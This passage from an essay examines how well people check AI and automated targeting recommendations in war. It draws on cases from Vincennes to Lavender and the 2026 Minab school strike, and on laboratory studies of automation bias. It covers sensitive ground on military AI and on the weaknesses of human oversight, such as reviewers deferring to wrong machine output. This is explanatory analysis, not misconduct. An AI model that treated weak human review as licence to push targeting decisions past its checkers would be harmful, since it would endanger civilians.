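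Carrying on works well with the release property if the target is a set of coordinates. The approval specifies a point on the ground, and conventional software can check that the drone is aiming at it. If the target is a vehicle that may have moved, onboard image recognition has to find it again, and may match the approval for one lorry to another of the same colour. The gate would find a valid approval for target t, but a neural network would have identified the vehicle as t. A short time limit and a small search area reduce the number of vehicles the network could confuse with the target, but they don't prove that it has found the right one.

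This is harder still when the approved target is a group. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A monitor could keep the drones inside the search area and make the approval expire after half an hour, but it couldn't establish which of the tanks hiding there had belonged to the formation. It also isn't clear that the commander's approval still covers any of them.

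## What happened when people approved machine recommendations in war?

Armed forces were approving or rejecting machine recommendations long before the machines used neural networks. The best-documented mistakes come from air defence, where investigators could compare radar recordings with what crews remembered. Those older systems followed rules written by programmers. More recent reports from Gaza and Iran concern learned systems, but there is much less evidence, and most of it comes from anonymous sources.

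### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's Aegis combat system, which used conventional automation, tracked it by radar. About seven minutes after take-off the Vincennes fired two missiles and destroyed the aircraft, Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

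Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, which recovered the Aegis recordings. They show an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the captain, Will Rogers, heard one operator report a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others call out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first treating the aircraft as a possible threat.

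According to the investigators, the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. To read an aircraft's transponder, the operator had to place a marker over it on the screen and keep moving the marker as the aircraft flew. The operator apparently left the marker over Bandar Abbas.

The false descent is harder to explain. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small screen and compare it with earlier readings. Fogarty's team blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", the habit of fitting evidence to an expected story. Some analysts have since proposed that the crew may have read another aircraft's altitude. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, and its old number had passed to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the Navy aircraft's altitude falling.

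Iran has never accepted that the attack was a mistake. David Carlson, who commanded an American frigate nearby and had judged the aircraft harmless, blamed Rogers's aggressiveness more than the equipment. Under all of these explanations except Iran's, the machine produced the right answer, but it never reached the person who made the decision.

### Patriot and allied aircraft, 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns, the machine's own output was wrong. Patriot also used conventional automation, classifying objects by speed, height and path. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, so the crew believed a missile was coming for them.

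The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the aircraft an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. The missile killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. Britain's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and that the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered many kinds that Iraq might not have. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react to threats but had given little attention to false alarms.

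The identification challenge was a weak check because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would reply. It could have corrected the machine only if the Tornado's transponder was working.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The radars had produced a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge had seconds to respond and ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", but didn't order it to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

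Analysts disagree about how much the crews were to blame. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, put much of the blame on the Army for training operators to trust the system without teaching them when it was likely to fail. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. A failure rate of one in a million would have been enough to cause a few incidents.

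### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

People make the same kind of mistake with very little help from machines. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. No computer had classified the helicopters as hostile. The pilots challenged them electronically but got no reliable friendly reply, partly because the helicopters were transmitting the wrong code for that area. The pilots then flew past to look.

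The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used. Their external fuel tanks made their outline more like a Hind's. The wingman then flew past and radioed "tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later told investigators that it meant only that there were two helicopters. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the missile launches.

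The crew of an American radar plane was responsible for controlling aircraft in the zone. They had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier but didn't warn the pilots. A court martial acquitted the one officer from that crew who stood trial, and the victims' families continued to dispute how the military had assigned blame.

The two pilots had eight minutes, twice as long as Rogers had, and both saw the target themselves. The second pilot's opinion helped little because that pilot already knew what the first had concluded. It would therefore be unfair to compare machine-assisted targeting with an imaginary human who has plenty of time and never misidentifies a helicopter.

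### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Most of what the public knows about Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024. The second relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that one system, Gospel, recommended buildings to attack, while another, Lavender, scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

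The officers said the army began to treat Lavender's list almost as an order about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. From then on, a person had to approve each target. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

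The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that the database was a list of people eligible for attack. It said its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

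Documents and recordings provide some evidence too. In November 2023, the military's website described Gospel as a tool that quickly produces recommendations for a human researcher. In a talk at Tel Aviv University earlier that year, which the *Guardian* later reported, the head of AI at the intelligence unit 8200 described software that starts from known members of an armed group and finds others like them. The unit had used it in Gaza in 2021. The speaker stressed that people made the decisions. The talk is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that Israel has had such a system, but it doesn't establish how officers used Lavender in 2023.

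The 20-second review time and the 10% error rate both rest on testimony, and no published document confirms either. The testimony is fairly credible because several officers gave broadly consistent accounts, some against their own interest. But six officers can't establish how long reviews took across a whole army, or whether the practice lasted for months.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly marked, but that figure is only an inference. The list changed over time, the army didn't attack everyone on it, and nobody outside the army has seen how it drew the sample. The true error rate could also be higher than the sample implied, because it depends on who counts as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source didn't consider militants. A checker who applied the same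 broad definition would have counted such people as correctly marked.

If the testimony is accurate, the approval step was poorly suited to catching Lavender's errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and that five of those 100 are women. Checking only the target's sex removes five names and leaves 95 mistakes among 995, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 9.5%. A reviewer who spent two minutes on the same check would do no better. To notice that Lavender had flagged a man because he shared a militant's name, the reviewer would need to examine the evidence behind the score, and the officers said that the army didn't require this.

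### What is known about AI in the Iran campaign

The US military acknowledges using Maven in Iran but hasn't published which targets the software found. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long people spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and did much of the work earlier. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on the *Washington Post*, officials had spent several years developing potential targets in Iran and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Some of the intelligence on individual targets was several years old.

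The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. That role is narrower than some headlines implied, but it could still influence an attack, since an analyst will look harder at a place the software has identified. The public evidence doesn't show how often this happened.

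### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Iranian authorities have given figures of up to 175.

The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Satellite images in Newswav's *Bombing of girls’ school in Iran that killed more than 150* show that a wall was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* adds that the school's painted walls were visible from space by 2018. A nearby clinic was also part of the compound until it was walled off between 2022 and 2024. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more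 targets than earlier reported* (2026) found that the clinic was hit too. Both buildings had been separated from the base before they were struck, which suggests that the planners were using an old outline of it.

CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* reported that a preliminary American assessment also found that the United States was "likely" responsible, hadn't meant to hit a school, and may have relied on dated intelligence.

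The most detailed official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, so neither a stray missile nor blast from the base explains the deaths. This conclusion is compatible with the American assessment, because planners can aim at a building without knowing what it is. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. It held that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, because they had not updated their intelligence or confirmed that the building was still a military objective. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

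Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission found US forces were relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and hadn't sufficiently verified it. This complicates the old-map explanation. If the finding is right, somebody had a recent reason to attack the building, and the decision should have included a fresh look at the site.

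Bloomberg published the fullest account of what went wrong in the targeting process, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it. The headline mentions only AI, but the text lists reliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. In this account, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

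Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence too, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

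Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven may only have passed on what the database contained, so the report, even if right, doesn't show that a learned system mistook a school for a barracks. American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years, and planners could have made the same mistake without a learned system. A more plausible criticism of the software is that it let staff process so many targets so quickly that nobody looked closely at this one. But people ordered the very large opening assault and made the cuts to the civilian-harm team.

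The Pentagon hasn't disclosed who approved the strike or how long that person had to decide. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which is likely given how Maven works. The warning that witnesses gave Congress on 16 September, which Oliverio reported, was about human approval in general and doesn't establish what happened at Minab.

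The Pentagon could answer some of these questions. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of its standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. But Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that leaders delayed ordering the third stage, a review of the intelligence, for months. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the main investigation had been nearly finished for months and would not be made public until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest.

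Even a provably correct release gate would probably have allowed this strike, because an approved and unchanged record can still be years out of date. A limit on the age of the evidence might have stopped it, if age was measured from when somebody last examined the building rather than when somebody last opened the file.

### Where the errors arose

For each decision, the table lists separately the information that went in, what the machine produced from it, how people received that output, and what they did. The Gaza row follows the officers' testimony, which Israel disputes, and the Minab row relies largely on unnamed officials cited by Bloomberg.

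| Case | Data | Machine's output | Presentation | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | correct | correct track | altitude hard to follow; code read from the wrong place | captain acted on false reports |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | no transponder reply | aircraft classified as a missile | no full picture of the airspace | crew accepted the classification |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | false radar returns | track of a missile that didn't exist | effect of "ready" in automatic mode not clear | nobody ordered the launch |
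| Black Hawks, 1994 | wrong transponder code | no identification as hostile | ambiguous radio call | two pilots misjudged what they saw |
| Lavender, from 2023 | training labels too broad | about 10% of names wrong | evidence behind the score not part of the check | about 20 seconds, mainly on the target's sex |
| Minab, 2026 | building still listed as military | site reportedly recommended | no warning that the record was old | approver and time unknown |

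Human approval failed in every case in the table, but a better classifier would have helped in only some of them. It could have saved the Tornado and might have reduced Lavender's mistakes. It would not have helped Iran Air 655, because Aegis was already tracking the aircraft correctly. At Minab, connecting two databases would have helped most.

More time would also have helped in some cases more than others. Rogers might have noticed that the aircraft was climbing if he'd had another two minutes. An officer in the Minab case would have learned nothing from rereading the same out-of-date file for an hour, though ten minutes with a recent satellite picture might have been enough. In several of these cases somebody else already had the missing fact: Carlson on the frigate, the crew of the radar plane, the analyst in 2019. The person who decided never received it, and wouldn't have learned it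 by approving more carefully.

These cases can't show how often approval works, because investigators study the strikes that killed the wrong people, and rejected nominations seldom leave a public record. Rogers's mistake is famous, but nobody has counted the airliners that other captains in the Gulf considered and didn't fire on. In practice, measuring how many machine errors people catch requires an experiment, because somebody has to know the right answers and record both the catches and the misses.

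## How well do people check machine recommendations, and what improves the checking?

In experiments, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count the errors people catch and miss. They look for two opposite failings, automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook problems it didn't flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output despite good reasons to rely on it. Someone can reject many recommendations and still approve ones that are wrong, so a reviewer's refusal rate is a poor measure of how well they check.

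### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves two, and one who catches 20% leaves eight. Reviewers also reject some good recommendations. The table allows for this, and includes a reviewer who distrusts the machine but can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong strikes | Right strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
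|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Catches 80% of errors, rejects 10% of good recommendations | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |
| Catches 20% of errors, rejects 10% of good recommendations | 8 | 81 | 9.0% |
| Rejects half of everything at random | 5 | 45 | 10% |

Random refusals halve the number of wrong strikes, which saves lives, but an army could get the same result by using the machine half as often.

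Good checking takes time. Ten reviewers working eight hours have 4,800 minutes between them, or 4.8 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations. If two people have to review each one, they get 2.4 minutes apiece. At the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process, ten reviewers would have about 58 seconds per target, even with only one person checking each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, because someone has to find a recent image and compare it with the record, ten people can check 320 recommendations a day, and checking 1,000 in a day would take 32 people.

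### Wrong advice in the laboratory

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with a partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

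People changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. Their willingness to follow the algorithm rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, they counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so these rates don't show who made the most mistakes. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with 50% for guessing, so many had little reason to trust their first answer.

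*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants saw eight pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

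When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 people in a university sample reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3% of the time. Accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the university sample and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The robot agreed in the other half of the trials, so the loss over the whole task was roughly half as large. People deferred to a plain machine that displayed text almost as often as to a talking humanoid.

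This was a memory test, and participants could not look at the symbols again once they had disappeared. It shows what people do when they are unsure and have nothing to check the machine against. Holbrook and colleagues intended this and did not try to reproduce military targeting.

Professionals can follow a wrong recommendation even with the evidence in front of them. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

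### Cadets, soldiers and volunteers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to the algorithm's answer 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. Both figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Before finding this difference, Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public could stand in for military operators because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task.

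Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training, including training with AI, explains the gap, but they acknowledge that their study can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% during practice compared with the public's 52%, and the statistical adjustment may not remove all of that advantage. The cadets also took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had seen a chatbot produce false information.

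The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust if, as seems likely, the count includes people who were already right and kept their answer. Each cadet had five easy rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of getting advice from an algorithm in each round, so 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with such advice. The study reports 516, so it almost certainly included the trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

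Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told it was still being tested. The public barely responded to this description. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement. In the experiment, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, though the cadets couldn't have known that. In a real unit, the value of relying on such a description would depend on the quality of the testing behind it.

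The largest military study found no automation bias. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the experiment, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross and which was published as *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

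This result is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, although Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study. But the study compares two sources of advice, and doesn't establish how many wrong recommendations people catch. A reviewer can be wary of software and still be bad at spotting its mistakes, like the reviewer in the table who refuses at random. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and an experiment like this can't easily recreate the conditions eight hours into a shift, when the machine has been right all day.

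Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that an effect exists and which conditions make it stronger, but the cadets' results suggest that such experiments are a poor guide to its size among people who do the job. Cadets are closer to those people, but they have never worked in a targeting cell. Studies of senior officers tend to measure attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI, not how well they check it. Few public experiments, if any, measure how many wrong targets experienced targeting staff catch in a realistic shift.

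### When the pair does worse than the machine alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

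The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). For example, in one set of experiments, people scored 81% at identifying birds from photographs, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews in the same set, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

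Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* offers a related explanation in its title. If people roughly average their own judgement with a machine's much better one, the result is worse than the machine's judgement alone.

This is a problem for designs in which the machine recommends actions but does not execute them. In the figures published in 2024, army analysts identified objects far more accurately than Maven did, which is the favourable case. As detectors improve, the unfavourable case, in which the machine is more accurate than the person checking it, will become more common.

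However, these experiments mostly measured overall performance, and a missed launcher and a wrongly bombed house lower accuracy equally. A reviewer who can only reject recommended strikes can't add a wrong one. Suppose a machine recommends 100 strikes, 10 of them wrong, and the reviewer rejects five of the wrong ones and 15 of the good ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 90% for the machine alone to 80% for the pair, but the number of wrong strikes halves. Whether that is worth losing 15 valid targets depends on what those targets would have done next.

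### Why reviewers repeat the machine's mistakes

A reviewer who sees a yellow box marked "launcher" may look for features that fit the label. The image itself can also mislead both the reviewer and the machine. For example, a crane photographed from directly above may look like a launcher to a neural network and to a person who hasn't seen the network's answer.

The second problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose that a machine gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong and that a reviewer, working alone on the same pictures, would also get 100 wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, only about 10 of the machine's 100 errors would fool the reviewer too. If they both struggle with the same cranes and the same smoke, the overlap might be 60. In general,

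P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the machine is wrong).

The last term is 10% in the first case and 60% in the second. The reviewer is 90% accurate in both, so an ordinary test of the reviewer's skill wouldn't reveal the difference.

A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulator made about as many automation errors as people working alone.

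### Judging first

If reviewers record their own answer before seeing the machine's, the machine can't influence that answer. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that showed the advice only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least.

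Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested veterinary radiologists in 2022 and found that those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first made them more stubborn but no better at telling good advice from bad. The participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all judged first. Most of the reversals Holbrook and colleagues recorded came from people with little confidence in their first answer, so writing an answer down does little for someone who was guessing.

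In targeting, an analyst who receives a picture because the software flagged it already knows part of the machine's answer. To hide that answer, the army would have to mix flagged pictures with unflagged ones. With four unflagged pictures for each flagged one, the 4.8 minutes per recommendation would be split among five pictures, leaving less than a minute for each.

### Independent sources

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation doesn't help if both rely on the same flawed evidence. If a picture of a building is misleading or out of date, the reviewer needs another picture, a radio intercept, or a call to someone who can see the building. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises an expert panel at which Neil Davison of the ICRC recommended such cross-checking so that users don't rely on the machine's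 output alone.

The case for giving reviewers a separate second source rests mostly on logic, but the logic is strong. Suppose ten wrong recommendations reach a reviewer, who catches four from the machine's picture. If a recent picture from another angle would expose half of the remaining six, it would prevent three more wrong strikes, which studying the first picture for longer would not do. A second source would probably have helped at Minab. The source has to be independent of the detector, which rules out a database entry that the same detector created.

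The order in which people receive conflicting evidence may also matter. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with a robot or human adviser and then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Robot and human advisers had almost the same influence. The dilemma had no right answer, so these changes weren't errors, but they suggest that whichever advice comes last has an advantage. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations at the same time, which would be easy to do with conflicting intelligence.

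Checking a recommendation against an independent source takes more time than any other remedy here. A mobile launcher may leave within minutes, when the next satellite pass may be hours away. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. If no second source is available in time, a commander has to decide whether the first is good enough alone.

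### Confidence scores and abstention

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the recommendations with a score of 90% are correct. Displaying scores alone seems to do little to improve decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that showed the AI's confidence and those that didn't. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that scores made people's trust follow the AI's reliability more closely but didn't improve their decisions. They suggested that, to decide better, people also need to know something the AI doesn't.

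Scores may be more useful for dividing up time. Ten reviewers could spend one minute on each of the 800 most confident recommendations and 20 minutes on each of the other 200. This takes 4,800 minutes, the same as spending 4.8 minutes on every recommendation, and works much better if most of the errors are among the 200. Errors among the 800 would get only one minute each, but checking a random few of the 800 at full length would give some warning of them.

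A machine can also abstain, making no recommendation when its confidence is low. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues studied this in 2022 with volunteers who looked for animals in wildlife photographs. The volunteers did best when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but weren't shown its prediction. This fits the idea that a machine's prediction can influence a reviewer even when its confidence is low.

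Abstention should reduce the number of errors that reach reviewers, but the remaining errors will be more convincing, and people often miss things that are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

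Some or all of the benefit of a better machine can be lost if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If a machine makes 10 errors and reviewers catch 80%, two get through. If developers halve the errors to five but reviewers now catch only 60%, two still get through.

### Explanations

An explanation might highlight the pixels that most affected the machine's answer or list the reports behind a score. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on checking on average, though many people expect them to improve it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found a possible reason. Most participants never learned whether their answers had been right, so they couldn't discover when to believe the machine's explanations.

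In studies that gave explanations without this feedback, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the uncertainty range is −0.18 to 0.48. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any conditions with feedback, and none compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Still, the result is plausible, and it suggests that armies should teach people to use explanations on practice cases with known answers, because in war they often don't find out what the right answer was.

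Explanations can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. In the Israeli experiment, more detail made people as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as those proposed by intelligence officers, which helps only if the software is right. On the panel that Woodcock summarises, Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO added that users may not have time to read a long explanation.

The most useful explanations probably give the reviewer something to check. An analyst who reads "Launcher, because of a tube more than six metres long" can look for the tube and measure it, while one who reads "Launcher, 94%" can only decide whether to believe it.

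### Pauses and workload caps

A system can refuse an approval until some time has passed. Buçinca and colleagues' results offer some support for this delay, since one of their three designs made people wait. But a 30-second pause on each of 1,000 recommendations adds up to 500 minutes, which is longer than a reviewer's shift. In air defence, a pause may take up most of the time available.

A workload cap limits how many recommendations a person may review in a shift. The best evidence for such a cap is indirect. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people supervise an automated engine monitor while flying a simulated aircraft and managing its fuel. People whose automation had been steadily reliable caught only about a third of its failures. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Their other work seems to have stopped them from checking.

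At 15 minutes per check, the cap would be 32 recommendations per reviewer per day. Ten reviewers would leave 680 of the 1,000 unexamined, and if nobody can strike an unexamined target, the army loses most of the speed it bought the software for. This drawback is easier to see than those of the other remedies, and it probably makes the cap the first one a commander would suspend in a crisis. A cap also would not improve a poor check.

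### Seeded errors and training

A supervisor can slip recommendations known to be wrong into the queue and record which ones reviewers catch. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The practice gives reviewers feedback, makes wrong recommendations less rare, and measures how often reviewers catch them, which is otherwise almost impossible to observe in war. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards.

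If supervisors seed 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors and a team catches 40, its measured catch rate is 80%, and its true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The seeds take about 5% of the reviewers' time. A reviewer who misses one has approved a strike on a false target, so the release gate would need a list of seeds and a rule that it never releases a weapon against them. This rule is easy to specify, and it is easy to prove that the gate follows it. It is harder to test for unexpected mistakes, because supervisors can seed only the kinds they have thought of. A team that reliably catches fake launchers may still approve a strike on a school because a database is out of date.

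Armies control training more directly than any other remedy, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it along with better design and procedures. The cadets' results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of training. In Skitka and colleagues' flight-simulator study, which did test training, crews who learned about automation bias were less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems that the automation had failed to report. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced automation failures during training checked the automation's later advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

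Practice with real failures therefore looks more promising than a lecture about bias. But practice on one version of the software teaches people that version's mistakes, and the next update may make different ones. Medical research offers little evidence on whether the benefits last. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most measured short-term performance on a task. It also found that benefits depended on training, workflow and how well people's trust matched the system's reliability.

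### Authority to refuse

Reviewers also have to be able to act on their doubts. An analyst may be allowed to reject any target but work in a unit that rewards people for the number they approve. There is little experimental evidence on this from targeting, but a study of nurses suggests that a formal rule may not be enough. In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade the nurses to accept such an order by telephone, but 21 were on their way to give the drug when the researchers stopped them.

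Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 with a drug that the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Sixteen of the 18 nurses didn't go through with the order. Nurses in both studies had grounds to refuse, but those in the second also knew enough to recognise the mistake and had someone to ask. An analyst with 58 seconds, one picture and no link to the people who collected it is in much the same position as the nurses in the first study.

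## What do weapons rules require, and should a human decision be compulsory?

No treaty explicitly requires a person to approve each attack or guarantees an analyst a minimum time to check a target. The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan and order attacks, whatever tools they use. More specific rules for learned systems come from legal reviews of new weapons and from national policies such as the Pentagon's. UN talks on such rules have yet to produce a binding text.

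### Legal review before a weapon enters service

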